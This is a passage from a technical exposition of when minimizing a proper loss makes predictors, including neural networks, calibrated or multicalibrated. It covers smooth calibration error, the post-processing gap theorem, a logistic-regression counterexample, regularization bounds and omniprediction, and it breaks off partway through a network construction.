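# Whether minimizing a proper loss makes neural networks multicalibrated

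## Proper losses, calibration and multicalibration

A probabilistic classifier gives each case a number between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability of some event, such as a patient relapsing. Developers usually train classifiers by minimizing a loss, a formula that scores each prediction against the outcome. They adjust the classifier to make its average loss on the data as low as they can. Users then read the output as a probability. Calibration and a stronger condition called multicalibration are ways to define when this is justified, and the theory covered here is about when minimizing a loss is enough on its own to achieve them.

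Each case is a pair (x, y) drawn from a fixed population, where x is the information available for prediction and the label y is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A predictor is a function f that gives each x a probability f(x) that y is 1. The ground truth is the true conditional probability f*(x) = E[y | x], where E denotes the average over the population. Nobody observes f* directly; a hospital, for example, learns whether a patient relapsed but not what her risk was. A loss function ℓ(y, v) assigns a penalty to the prediction v when the label is y, and the expected loss of f is E[ℓ(y, f(x))].

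### Proper losses

A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the reported probability equals the true one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared loss, (y − v)², is the simplest example. Take cases in which the true rate is 0.6, and suppose a predictor reports v on all of them. It incurs (1 − v)² six times in ten and v² four times in ten, so its expected loss is

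0.6(1 − v)² + 0.4v² = 0.24 + (v − 0.6)².

If an event has a 60 percent chance of happening, reporting 0.6 gives an expected squared loss of 0.24, and reporting 0.8 gives 0.28. Cross-entropy, or log loss, for a reported probability v is log(1/v) when the event happens and log(1/(1 − v)) when it does not. With natural logarithms, the same two reports have expected losses of about 0.673 and 0.778. Many reasonable-looking losses are not proper. The absolute error |y − v|, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.2v. This is lowest at v = 1, so a developer who minimized it would get a predictor that treats a 60 percent chance as a certainty.

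The algebra carries over to a whole population. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the field, write it as

E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(f(x) − f*(x))²] + E[(y − f*(x))²].

The cross term vanishes because, for any given x, the difference y − f*(x) averages to zero. The right-hand side is then the squared distance of the predictor from the truth plus a noise term that doesn't depend on f. Minimizing squared loss over a collection of predictors therefore finds the one nearest to f*, even though f* is unknown. But the developer can't determine that distance from the loss alone. An expected loss of 0.24 could come from a perfect predictor of events that each have a true probability of 0.6. It could also come from a predictor that always outputs 0.6 when x fully determines the outcome and 60% of the events occur, but the pattern is too complex for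 the predictor to capture.

### Calibration and its measurement

A predictor f is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns probability v, a fraction v have outcome 1, so that E[y | f(x) = v] = v for every value v that it uses. A decision maker can then take the predictions at face value. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true probabilities would therefore carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain was at least 0.1. The same threshold is still the best policy for someone who has only a calibrated forecast. But a calibrated predictor isn't necessarily useful. One that reports the population average for everyone is perfectly calibrated, yet it doesn't distinguish one case from another.

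Real predictors are at best approximately calibrated, and how far they fall short is hard to measure. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, E[ |E[y | f(x)] − f(x)| ], the average gap between a prediction and the frequency of 1s among the cases that received it. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes two defects in this measure. First, it cannot in general be estimated from a finite sample, because a network may give every case a slightly different prediction, leaving no cases with the same f(x) to average over. Second, it is discontinuous. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, a with label 0 and b with label 1. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to both has an expected calibration error of 0, but one that assigns 1/2 − ε to a and 1/2 + ε to b has an error of 1/2 − ε, however small ε is. Practitioners commonly avoid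 the sampling problem by sorting predictions into bins of equal width, but in this example the result then depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. An odd number puts both predictions in the middle bin, where the errors cancel, and an even number puts them in separate bins.

Smooth calibration error avoids both defects. It is the largest value of

E[η(f(x)) · (y − f(x))]

over all functions η from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] that are 1-Lipschitz, which means that η can change by no more than its input does. Without the Lipschitz restriction the best η would be the sign of the error at each predicted value, and the formula would give back the expected calibration error. With it, η has to treat nearly equal predictions nearly alike. In the two-case example η can differ by at most 2ε between the two predictions, so the smooth error is at most ε(1/2 − ε). For ε = 0.01 that is 0.0049, against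 an expected calibration error of 0.49. More generally, as Gopalan and Hu show, moving a predictor's outputs by some average amount moves its smooth calibration error by at most twice that amount.

This stability is one reason why proofs about neural networks use the smooth version. Błasiok and colleagues gave another by relating the smooth error to the average change in predictions needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. Up to constant factors, the smooth error is at most this distance and at least its square, and they showed that no measure based on predictions and labels alone can track the distance more tightly. For networks in particular, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) observe in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a few extra layers can compute a Lipschitz correction to a network's output, but a network can't be expected to represent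 an arbitrarily jagged one.

Smooth calibration error can be tiny even when trusting the predictions leads to a large loss, as the two-case example also shows. Suppose someone can either take a sure payment of 0.6 or guess the label and receive 1 if she is right. If she trusts the predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, she values the bet at only 0.51 and takes the 0.6. But she would have won every time by guessing 0 when the prediction was 0.49 and 1 when it was 0.51. Theorems that bound only the smooth calibration error therefore don't rule out such losses.

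### Calibration within groups

Even perfect calibration holds only on average over the population. Suppose a forecaster announces a 40 percent chance of rain every day for two towns, one on the coast and one inland. Over the year, it rains on 60 percent of days on the coast and 20 percent of days inland. The average across both towns is 40 percent, so the forecaster is calibrated, but her forecasts are 20 percentage points too low on the coast and 20 points too high inland.

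Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to rule out errors of this kind, out of concern about discrimination. A lender's algorithm could give every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average repayment rate. It would be calibrated on the community as a whole but would turn away members who were well able to repay. Calibration on a few broad groups is too coarse to prevent this, while calibration on every possible subset would require a perfect forecast, since even the days on which it rained are a subset. Multicalibration instead requires calibration on groups that a computation of limited complexity, such as a small decision tree, can identify from the data available in advance. The groups may overlap, and a richer family of computations gives a stronger guarantee.

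A slightly more general form of the definition suits neural networks better. In place of groups it has auditors, functions c(x, f(x)) with values in [−1, 1] that look for a systematic error in the predictions. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, the source of the central theorem of this subject, define a predictor as multicalibrated for a class C of auditors, with tolerance γ, if

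|E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ for every c in C.

The auditor c weights the error on each case, y − f(x). If the errors average to zero at every value of c, the positive and negative terms cancel. For the two towns, let c be 1 on the coast and −1 inland. If each town has the same number of forecasts, the weighted errors average 0.2, and the forecaster fails for any γ below that. The 2017 definition corresponds to auditors that are a function of x times a function of f(x), whereas here an auditor may combine x and f(x) in any way, as a small network with both as inputs would.

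Ordinary calibration is the special case in which auditors depend on x only through f(x). If C contains every 1-Lipschitz function of f(x), the smooth calibration error is at most γ. The expected calibration error is also at most γ if C contains every bounded function of f(x).

An auditor that takes only the values 0 and 1 defines a group, and the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. The formula averages over the entire population, so the mean error within a group can be as large as γ divided by the group's share of the population. If γ = 0.01, the mean error is at most 0.1 for a group that makes up 10% of the population. For a group that makes up 1%, the bound is 1, which is no constraint. A claim that a predictor is multicalibrated therefore means little without the class of auditors, the tolerance and the group sizes.

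Multiaccuracy is the weaker condition in which auditors have access to x but not the prediction f(x). It requires the average prediction in each group to be right, but individual predictions can still be wrong. Suppose the forecaster now always predicts 60 percent on the coast, which is correct. Inland, where the true chance is always 20 percent, she switches between 10 and 30 percent in a pattern too irregular for the auditors to reproduce. Her inland average is right, so an auditor that uses only the town and the date finds no error. An auditor that also uses the forecast can take the value 1 on inland days with a forecast of 30 percent, −1 on inland days with a forecast of 10 percent, and 0 on the coast. Averaged over all days, including those on the coast, the auditor's value times the outcome minus the forecast is −0.05, which reveals that she gave different forecasts for inland days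 with the same true chance.

### Passing every test in a class

Another way to judge a predictor is to ask whether outcomes simulated from its predictions can be distinguished from real ones. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, developed this idea from cryptography and complexity theory. In their example, a medical board receives patient files, each with a five-year outcome. One version contains the real outcomes. The other simulates each patient's outcome with a coin that lands on 1 with probability f(x), the predictor's estimate. A test A takes the file, the outcome and perhaps the prediction as input, and accepts or rejects. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class of tests if every test in the class accepts at nearly the same rate in both versions.

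This turns out to be multicalibration in another form, and the reason is short. For a given patient the outcome has only two possible values, so all that matters about the test is what it returns when y is 1 and what it returns when y is 0. Write c(x, f(x)) for the first result minus the second, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. Patients and predictions have the same distribution in both versions. The acceptance rate can differ only because 1s turn up more or less often than predicted among the patients for whom the outcome would change the verdict, and the difference between the two rates is

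E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))].

Multicalibration bounds this quantity by γ, so if a predictor is multicalibrated for a class of auditors, every test whose difference function belongs to the class has an advantage of at most γ. In the two-town example, a test that accepts whenever the town is the coastal one and it rained accepts 30 percent of real records and 20 percent of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.1. The auditor that assigns 1 to the coastal town gives the same value.

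The correspondence also holds in the other direction. Dwork and colleagues showed how to turn each group into a test and each test into a pair of groups of about the same complexity. Multiaccuracy corresponds to tests without access to the prediction, and multicalibration to tests that take it as an input. They also studied tests with fuller access to the predictor.

A multicalibrated predictor f need not be close to f*, because multicalibration is guaranteed only relative to the tests a checker is able to run. Suppose every outcome is fixed in advance, half of them 1 and half 0, by a rule that no efficient computation can distinguish from coin tossing. A predictor that outputs 1/2 everywhere is then off by 1/2 in every case, yet it passes every efficient test.

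### When training cannot reach the truth

The ground truth f* minimizes every proper loss. It is also multicalibrated for every class of auditors, because y − f*(x) averages to zero at each x, however an auditor weights x. A predictor f with nearly the same expected squared loss is nearly multicalibrated. If its loss exceeds that of f* by δ, then by the decomposition above the average squared distance between f and f* is δ, so no auditor with values in [−1, 1] has a correlation larger than √δ with the residual y − f(x). For example, reporting 0.8 where the truth is 0.6 gives an excess loss of 0.04, so the bound is 0.2.

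However, training searches only a limited class of predictors, such as the networks of a given size, and there is seldom reason to think that the class contains anything close to f*. The excess loss δ may then be large and the bound √δ too weak to be useful. But a predictor can be multicalibrated without being close to f*. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that if circuits of size s can recognize the groups, and each group makes up at least a share g of the population, then a circuit of size on the order of s/(α⁴g) computes a predictor calibrated on all of them to within α, however complicated f* may be. Their proof builds the predictor by repeatedly correcting the violations that an auditor finds. If a class contains such a predictor, minimizing the loss still may not select it, because another predictor in the class may have a lower loss without being multicalibrated. For example, the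 loss minimizer can be miscalibrated even in logistic regression, a standard model with very few parameters.

Błasiok and colleagues give another reason to doubt a positive answer to their own question. A multicalibrated predictor, after a simple adjustment of its outputs for each loss, performs at least about as well as any predictor in a benchmark class on every convex Lipschitz loss, a property known as omniprediction. It would be somewhat surprising if minimizing one loss gave a guarantee for all of them.

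A predictor can also compete with a benchmark class on many losses without being calibrated. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with labels that the benchmark class cannot distinguish from fair coin tosses, so a constant prediction of 1/2 competes with every member of the class. Consider a predictor that predicts 1 when the label is 1 and 1/2 otherwise. Its predictions are always at least as close to the label as 1/2 is, so it also competes with the class on every convex Lipschitz loss, but its average prediction is 0.75 for an event that occurs half the time. Competing with a benchmark class is therefore too weak an assumption to imply calibration. In training, we can instead assume that the predictor has nearly the lowest loss in the class being searched. The question is whether such a predictor must be multicalibrated even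 when the class does not contain the true probabilities.

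## Proof that a near-optimal predictor is calibrated

A predictor's calibration depends on whether someone could lower its loss by relabelling its outputs, that is, by choosing a function κ from [0, 1] to [0, 1] and replacing every prediction f(x) with κ(f(x)). In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok and colleagues start from an exact statement. For any strictly proper loss ℓ, a predictor f is perfectly calibrated if and only if

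E[ℓ(y, f(x))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, κ(f(x)))] for every κ.

Suppose first that f is calibrated. Among the cases with prediction v, the label is 1 with probability v, so no κ(v) has a lower expected loss than v. Averaging over v gives the inequality. Now suppose that f is not calibrated, and let κ(v) = E[y | f(x) = v]. Replacing v with κ(v) strictly lowers the expected loss wherever the two differ and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, so the inequality fails for this κ.

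For example, a decision tree sorts cases into leaves and assigns a number to each leaf. Relabelling its outputs changes only those numbers, so the result is another tree of the same size. A tree with the lowest expected loss for its size is therefore perfectly calibrated, however crudely it sorts the cases. Neural networks can be expected to incorporate only smooth corrections, so the statement for them must be limited to such corrections and allow for small errors.

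### The post-processing gap

Błasiok and colleagues allow only those κ for which the change η(v) = κ(v) − v is 1-Lipschitz. A correction of this kind never reverses the order of two predictions, and it at most doubles the distance between them. The post-processing gap of f is the amount by which the best such correction would lower the expected loss. For squared loss,

gap(f) = E[(y − f(x))²] − min E[(y − κ(f(x)))²],

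where the minimum is over the allowed κ. Writing smCE for the smooth calibration error, the theorem is

smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 2·smCE.

Both halves come from expanding a square. For the upper bound, take any allowed correction κ(v) = v + η(v). Its expected loss is

E[(y − f(x))²] − 2E[(y − f(x))·η(f(x))] + E[η(f(x))²].

The function η is 1-Lipschitz with values in [−1, 1], so the expectation in the middle term is at most smCE. The last term is never negative. The correction therefore lowers the loss by at most 2·smCE.

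For the lower bound, take any 1-Lipschitz η with values in [−1, 1] and let β = E[(y − f(x))·η(f(x))] be its correlation with the error. Move each prediction v to v + βη(v), and if the result falls outside [0, 1], cut it off at 0 or 1. The cut-off can only bring a prediction closer to its label, and the change in v remains 1-Lipschitz. By the same expansion, with βη in place of η, the loss falls by at least

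2β² − β²·E[η(f(x))²] ≥ β².

The gap is therefore at least β² for every η, including the one with the largest correlation, for which β = smCE.

The constants are the best possible. If the label is a fair coin toss and the predictor always reports 1/2 + ε, the smooth calibration error is ε and the gap is ε². The earlier two-case example, with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, nearly reaches the upper bound. The best allowed correction moves these predictions to 0.48 and 0.52 and lowers the loss from 0.2401 to 0.2304, so the gap is 0.0097, nearly twice the smooth calibration error of 0.0049.

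The proof bounds the square of the smooth calibration error, so it guarantees a small error only when the possible reduction in loss is much smaller. To be sure of an error below 0.01, a developer has to know that no correction would lower the squared loss by more than 0.0001.

### Cross-entropy and logits

Most classifiers minimize cross-entropy, but the theorem fails if we substitute cross-entropy for squared loss in the definition of the gap. Suppose two equally likely cases have true probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and a predictor reports ε and 1 − ε. As ε shrinks, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05. The expected cross-entropy grows without limit, because the loss is log(1/ε) each time the unlikely outcome occurs. Correcting the predictions to 0.1 and 0.9 would reduce the expected loss to 0.325. The gap is therefore about 1.06 when ε is one in a million and grows without limit as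 ε shrinks, so no fixed multiple of the smooth calibration error can bound it.

Błasiok and colleagues solve this by letting corrections act on the logit, t = ln(v/(1 − v)). A network normally computes t first and then converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Developers who add layers usually insert them before the sigmoid, so this is also the natural place for a correction. In terms of the logit, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^t) − yt. The dual post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected loss from replacing t with t + η(t), where η is 1-Lipschitz with values in [−4, 4]. The dual smooth calibration error is the largest value of |E[(y − f(x))·w(t)]| over functions w of the logit that are 1/4-Lipschitz with values in [−1, 1]. The bounds become

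2·(dual smCE)² ≤ dual gap ≤ 4·(dual smCE).

The slope of ln(1 + e^t) at t is σ(t), which is the prediction f(x), and this slope changes at a rate of at most 1/4. Moving a logit by s therefore raises ln(1 + e^t) by at least f(x)·s and at most f(x)·s + s²/8, so the expected loss falls by at most E[(y − f(x))·s] and at least E[(y − f(x))·s] − E[s²]/8. Every allowed change s is four times an allowed w, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, take a w with correlation β and set s = 4βw. The loss then falls by at least 4β² − 2β² = 2β².

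The sigmoid changes by at most a quarter of the change in the logit, so every 1-Lipschitz function of the prediction is a 1/4-Lipschitz function of the logit. The dual error is therefore at least as large as the ordinary smooth calibration error, and both are small when the dual gap is small. In the example where ε is one in a million, the dual error is 0.1 and the dual gap is 0.4. The limit of 4 on each correction keeps the gap from growing further.

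The same proof covers any proper loss whose dual form has a slope that changes at a bounded rate. According to Błasiok and colleagues, this includes all the common ones. The proof also works when w depends on x as well as on the prediction, which extends the result from calibration to multicalibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the bounds to more than two classes, which is needed for language models.

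A predictor can have a small gap for one loss and still gain a lot under another, as the earlier bet on the label showed. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that however small the smooth calibration error is, some bounded proper loss may fall from 1 to 0 after relabelling. Suppose half the cases have label 1 and receive a prediction of 0.49, while the other half have label 0 and receive 0.51. The smooth calibration error is only 0.0051. The loss that is 1 when the prediction is on the wrong side of 1/2 and 0 otherwise is proper, though not strictly. Under this loss, the predictor incurs 1 on every case, and swapping its two outputs would reduce that to 0.

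Gopalan and colleagues prove that adding random noise to the predictions restores a guarantee for all bounded proper losses at once, with an error that depends on the smooth calibration error. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that without noise, estimating the largest gain from relabelling the predictions, over all proper losses, is information-theoretically hard, even if only 1-Lipschitz relabellings are allowed.

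### Logistic regression can be miscalibrated

The scikit-learn user guide claims that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it directly optimizes log loss. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with one input variable, x. Half the cases have label 0, with x uniform on [−3, 1], and half have label 1, with x uniform on [−1, 3]. The label is therefore always 0 when x is below −1 and always 1 when x is above 1, and both labels are equally likely in between.

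Logistic regression fits a curve of the form σ(ax + b). The example is symmetric, so b = 0, and minimizing the expected log loss gives a slope a of about 1.45.

| Range of x | Share of cases | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| −1 to 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 1 to 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.81 to 0.99 |

Only half of the cases to which the model assigns 0.7 have label 1, while all of those to which it assigns 0.9 do. The expected calibration error is about 0.12. Yet the model class contains a perfectly calibrated predictor, the constant 1/2, which has slope zero. Logistic regression does not select it because its log loss is 0.693, against 0.424 for the fitted curve. The ground truth has a loss of 0.347, but no curve in the class comes close to it.

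The missing correction would flatten the middle of the curve and steepen the ends. For example, it could set every logit between −0.9 and 0.9 to zero and replace every other logit with twice its distance from the nearer endpoint, keeping its sign. This correction is allowed and lowers the loss from 0.424 to about 0.382. Logistic regression can't express it because its logit has to be a straight line in x, but a small network can compute it exactly with two hidden units that each output the positive part of a linear function.

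### From the theorem to deep networks

By the theorem, whether a network is calibrated depends on whether a simple correction to its predictions could still reduce the loss after training. Błasiok and colleagues give three reasons to expect that it couldn't for deep networks, though they prove some of these more fully than others.

One reason is that if adding a few layers and retraining would noticeably lower a leading model's loss on new data, its developers would probably have done so. This argument is informal, but the paper proves a result for an idealized version of the procedure. If a correction requires extra size b, the procedure compares the best model of size s with the best model of size s + b, and keeps enlarging the model until the improvement is at most α. Squared loss starts at no more than 1 and falls by more than α at each enlargement, so the procedure stops after at most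 1/α enlargements. The final model's gap is at most α, because a correction with a larger gain would have produced a better model of size s + b and the procedure would have continued. With α = 0.01, a hundred enlargements suffice for a smooth calibration error of at most 0.1. The proof assumes a method for finding the best model of each size, which nobody has for neural networks.

Another reason is regularization. Suppose that training minimizes

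E[(y − f(x))²] + λμ(f),

where μ(f) measures the complexity of the model, such as its depth, and λ sets the price of complexity. The authors assume that the model class contains every allowed correction of each of its members and that a correction raises μ by at most 1. Let f be the minimizer and κ any correction. The corrected model κ(f) has a regularized loss at least as high as that of f, and its penalty is higher by at most λ. Its squared loss can therefore be lower by at most λ. So the gap is at most λ, and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ.

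The proof is complete, but developers don't train networks by finding the exact minimum of such an objective. Its relevance to trained networks depends on the implicit regularization hypothesis, an informal belief among theorists that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, acts as if it minimizes a loss with a complexity penalty. No one has identified the exact penalty. If the hypothesis is true and correcting the predictor increases the penalty only slightly, then the trained network is calibrated.

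The remaining reason is a conjecture about gradient descent. It may be easy to update a deep network's parameters so that it computes κ(f(x)) instead of f(x), and gradient descent might then make any such change that lowers the loss before training ends. Błasiok and colleagues call this speculative and offer no proof. They also point out that a full proof would first need definitions of "network", "gradient descent" and "natural distribution" that match practice.

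All of these arguments concern the loss on the whole population, whereas training lowers the loss on a finite set of examples. The authors use this difference to explain why the small image classifiers of the early 2000s were well calibrated, the much larger ones of around 2017 were not, and more recent ones are again. Around 2017, developers trained networks on small datasets until the networks fit every training label. Suppose such a network assigns 0.999 to a set of training images that all have label 1, and also to new images of which only 90% do. Lowering 0.999 to 0.9 would reduce the squared loss on the new images by about 0.01, but it would increase the loss on the training images, so training does not make the change. With a massive dataset the two losses are nearly equal, so if no simple change to the network's predictions would lower the training loss much, none would lower the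 loss on new data much either. This explanation fits the pattern, but others might too, since architectures and training methods also changed during this time.

### Regularization with finite data

Later work tries to prove calibration for training on a finite sample. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, replace the abstract penalty μ(f) with a standard one, the squared norm ‖f‖² of the predictor. Training then minimizes the average squared loss on n examples plus λ‖f‖². They assume that the class contains every correction of its members and that no member has a norm above 1. If training comes within err of the minimum, then with probability at least 1 − δ

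smCE ≤ √(λ + err) + 6R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The first term bounds the smooth calibration error on the training data, and the proof is the same as for the abstract penalty. The other two terms bound the difference between the training data and the population. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in the class can match random signs on n points. It is larger for richer classes. Unlike the population theorem, this bound accounts for imperfect optimization and limited data.

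The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Some corrections double the steepness of a function around a given value. Applied repeatedly, they turn a continuous function into something close to a jump, and for many norms, including the one in the authors' main example, the norm then grows without limit. That example is kernel ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points. Fujisawa and Futami prove that with bumps of the form exp(−|x − x′|) and a single input, the full space of functions contains all its corrections. They also show that this fails with several inputs or with Gaussian bumps. For the single-input case they state the bound

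smCE ≤ √(λ + err) + 30/√(nλ) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Even taken as stated, this requires a lot of data. With λ = 0.01, the first term is at least 0.1, and the second does not fall to 0.1 until n reaches nine million. For a fixed λ, the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), but only down to √λ. If λ shrinks with n to balance the two terms, the bound falls as n^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as much data.

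The proof also has a gap. The bound allows norms as large as 1/√λ, at which the penalty λ‖f‖² reaches 1. The argument for the first term then gives √(1 + err), which does not constrain the calibration error. The argument does establish that the squared smooth calibration error on the training data is at most err plus the amount by which the best correction would raise the penalty. This bound is small if a function of modest norm already fits the data well.

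For several inputs, they use universal kernels, which can approximate any continuous function, and state a slower rate of n^(−1/4) for fixed λ. The proof for this case treats the loss of the regularized minimizer as equal to the lowest loss of any function, although regularization generally keeps it higher. The proof also differs in relying on the predictor approaching the ground truth, which implies calibration without any theorem about corrections.

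Fujisawa and Futami's experiments are consistent with the general picture. On synthetic data with one input, the smooth calibration error was high for very small λ, fell to a minimum and then rose. With logistic loss and an extremely large λ, it fell again toward zero because the model predicted the average for everyone. They also used the method to recalibrate small neural networks trained on driving scenes and pathology images. Recalibration fits a correction to an existing model's scores, so it has only one input. The error fell with more recalibration examples.

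Futami and Nitanda's *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) comes closest to the conjecture about gradient descent. They bound the difference between the training and population errors for all predictors in a class at once, without assuming that the class contains its corrections. To bound the training error, they use the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit, which is f(x) − y on each example. Smooth calibration error is a correlation with this quantity, so it is at most the average of |f(x) − y|, and an algorithm that makes this average small also makes the smooth calibration error small.

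They apply this to two-layer networks with many hidden units, in which gradient descent adjusts only the hidden weights. They assume that the network's neural tangent kernel separates the two labels with a fixed margin. With enough data, both the smooth calibration error and the misclassification rate then fall below ε after on the order of 1/ε² steps. But the misclassification rate can be close to zero only if x almost determines the label. In the logistic-regression example, the label is a coin toss in half of all cases, so the average of |f(x) − y| over the population is at least 1/4 for every predictor, and the method gives no useful bound.

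Futami and Nitanda avoid the margin assumption for gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. However, they require each tree to be at least as deep as the number of input features. With 20 features, a tree can then have about a million leaves, and their bound is informative only if the sample is much larger than that. For networks, gradient descent has been proven to yield calibration only when the network also learns to predict the labels almost perfectly. The conjecture concerns networks that remain far from the ground truth, and it is still open.

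## Proof that large networks are multicalibrated against smaller ones

Multicalibration is stronger than calibration because its auditors may use the input x as well as the prediction. Until 2023, proofs that loss minimization alone yields multicalibration applied only to predictors close to the ground truth. Błasiok and colleagues then proved the result for neural networks that may be far from the ground truth, except at a limited number of network sizes.

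### Predictors close to the truth

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, asked when training without any fairness constraint yields scores that are calibrated within groups. For a group attribute A, such as gender or the town, their calibration gap is

E[ |f(x) − E[y | f(x), A]| ],

the average difference between a prediction and the frequency of 1s among cases with the same prediction in the same group. They compare f with the true probability given both x and A. For squared loss, the excess loss of f over this benchmark equals the average squared distance between the two, so

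calibration gap ≤ √(excess loss).

The theorem has an additional factor of 4 because it also covers a related fairness criterion, but the proof for calibration works without it. Within a single group that makes up a share p of the population, the gap is at most √(excess loss / p).

The attribute A doesn't have to be part of x. Suppose the forecaster doesn't know which of the two towns she is forecasting for. Her best forecast is 0.4 every day, while the true chance of rain is 0.6 on the coast and 0.2 inland. Her excess loss is 0.04, so the bound is √0.04 = 0.2, which equals her error in each town.

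Liu and colleagues also showed that the square root is unavoidable. In their example, x is a random point on a circle of radius 1, and the true probability is highest in some unknown direction θ and falls off linearly away from it. The two groups are the halves of the circle on either side of a random line through the centre. A learner with n examples can estimate θ only to within an angle on the order of 1/√n. The excess loss is proportional to the square of this angle, but the calibration gap is at least the sine of the angle, divided by 2π. If the learner's direction is off by 0.1 radians, the excess loss is about 0.0003, the bound is 0.018, and the actual gap is at least 0.016.

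They trained logistic regression on the Adult dataset, which has 14 demographic features for 48,842 people, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They sorted the scores into deciles and, within each decile, compared how often people in different groups earned that much. The 95 percent confidence intervals for men and women overlapped in every decile, even when the model had no access to gender, and the results for race were similar. This is consistent with calibration, although overlapping intervals can't rule out small differences. With more training examples, both the loss and the differences between groups shrank.

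The bound is useful only if the excess loss is small, and a developer usually can't tell whether it is. In the earlier example, no efficient computation can distinguish the outcomes from coin tosses, so a predictor that always outputs 1/2 passes every efficient test. But its excess loss is 0.25, which makes the bound 0.5. A proof that covers such cases has to compare the predictor with other networks instead of with the true probabilities.

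### Why a stronger result seemed unlikely

The doubt arose from omniprediction, a multicalibrated predictor's ability to do well on many losses at once. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea. A predictor f is an omnipredictor for a set of losses and a benchmark class if, for every loss ℓ in the set, there is a function k_ℓ such that taking the action k_ℓ(f(x)) has an expected loss at most slightly above that of the best member of the class. The function k_ℓ may depend on the loss but not on the data, and is essentially the action that would be best if f(x) were the true probability. For squared loss, k_ℓ(v) = v. For absolute error, k_ℓ(v) is 1 when v is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

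Normally, a model has to be trained separately for each loss. In one of their examples, x consists of two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0.1 and 1, and the label is 1 with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If false positives and false negatives are equally costly, the best policy is to answer 1 when x₁ ≥ x₂. If a false negative costs three times as much, it is to answer 1 when the probability is at least 1/4, which means when 3x₁ ≥ x₂. A linear classifier can express either policy, but the two boundaries have different slopes, so adjusting the output of one classifier can't produce the other. An omnipredictor has to support both policies, so it can't be a linear function.

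Gopalan and colleagues proved that multicalibration is enough when the losses are convex and Lipschitz in the action. To see why, consider all cases with the same prediction v, of which a fraction v have label 1, and let c be a function from the benchmark class.

1. Replace the rival's actions on the cases with label 1 by their average, and do the same for the cases with label 0. Because the loss is convex, this can only lower the rival's expected loss.
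2. Multicalibration means that c(x) and the label are almost uncorrelated among these cases. Both averages are therefore close to the rival's average action over all the cases. Replacing them with that single action raises the loss only slightly, because the loss is Lipschitz.
3. The rival now takes the same action on every case with prediction v. The best single action for an event of probability v is k_ℓ(v), which is what someone who trusts f would choose.

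The total error is at most 2αB, where B is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and α is the absolute covariance between c(x) and the label within each level of prediction, averaged over levels. With α = 0.01 and B = 1, trusting f incurs at most 0.02 more loss than the best rival. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) points out that earlier online algorithms, which control the largest violation rather than the average, don't achieve omniprediction at the best rates.

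Training on a single loss could still produce a multicalibrated predictor, because it may search a much richer class than the class of auditors. That richer class may already contain the corrected predictors that earlier algorithms built step by step.

### How much a correction lowers the loss

Let L(f) = E[(y − f(x))²] be the expected squared loss, and suppose an auditor c has correlation

β = E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]

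with the error. Define a corrected predictor h by moving each prediction f(x) to f(x) + βc(x, f(x)) and cutting off the result at 0 or 1. Then L(h) ≤ L(f) − β².

The proof is the same as the earlier one for the lower bound on the post-processing gap, with c(x, f(x)) in place of η(f(x)). It works for any c with values in [−1, 1], so the correction may depend on x as well as on f(x). Hébert-Johnson and colleagues already used this kind of step in their algorithm.

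For the two towns with a forecast of 0.4 every day, the auditor that is 1 on the coast and −1 inland has β = 0.2. The correction changes the forecasts to 0.6 on the coast and 0.2 inland, which are the true chances. The expected loss falls from 0.24 to 0.20, a reduction of β² = 0.04.

### Building the correction into a network

Each node of a network in the theorem takes a weighted sum of the network's inputs and the outputs of earlier nodes, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a node is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is common in practice. Any node may feed into any later one, and the weights can be arbitrarily large. The size of a network is its number of nodes.

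Suppose f has n nodes and the auditor c has k. The corrected predictor h fits in a network with n + k + 2 nodes:

- The first n nodes compute f(x).
- The next k nodes take x and f(x) as inputs and compute c(x, f(x)).
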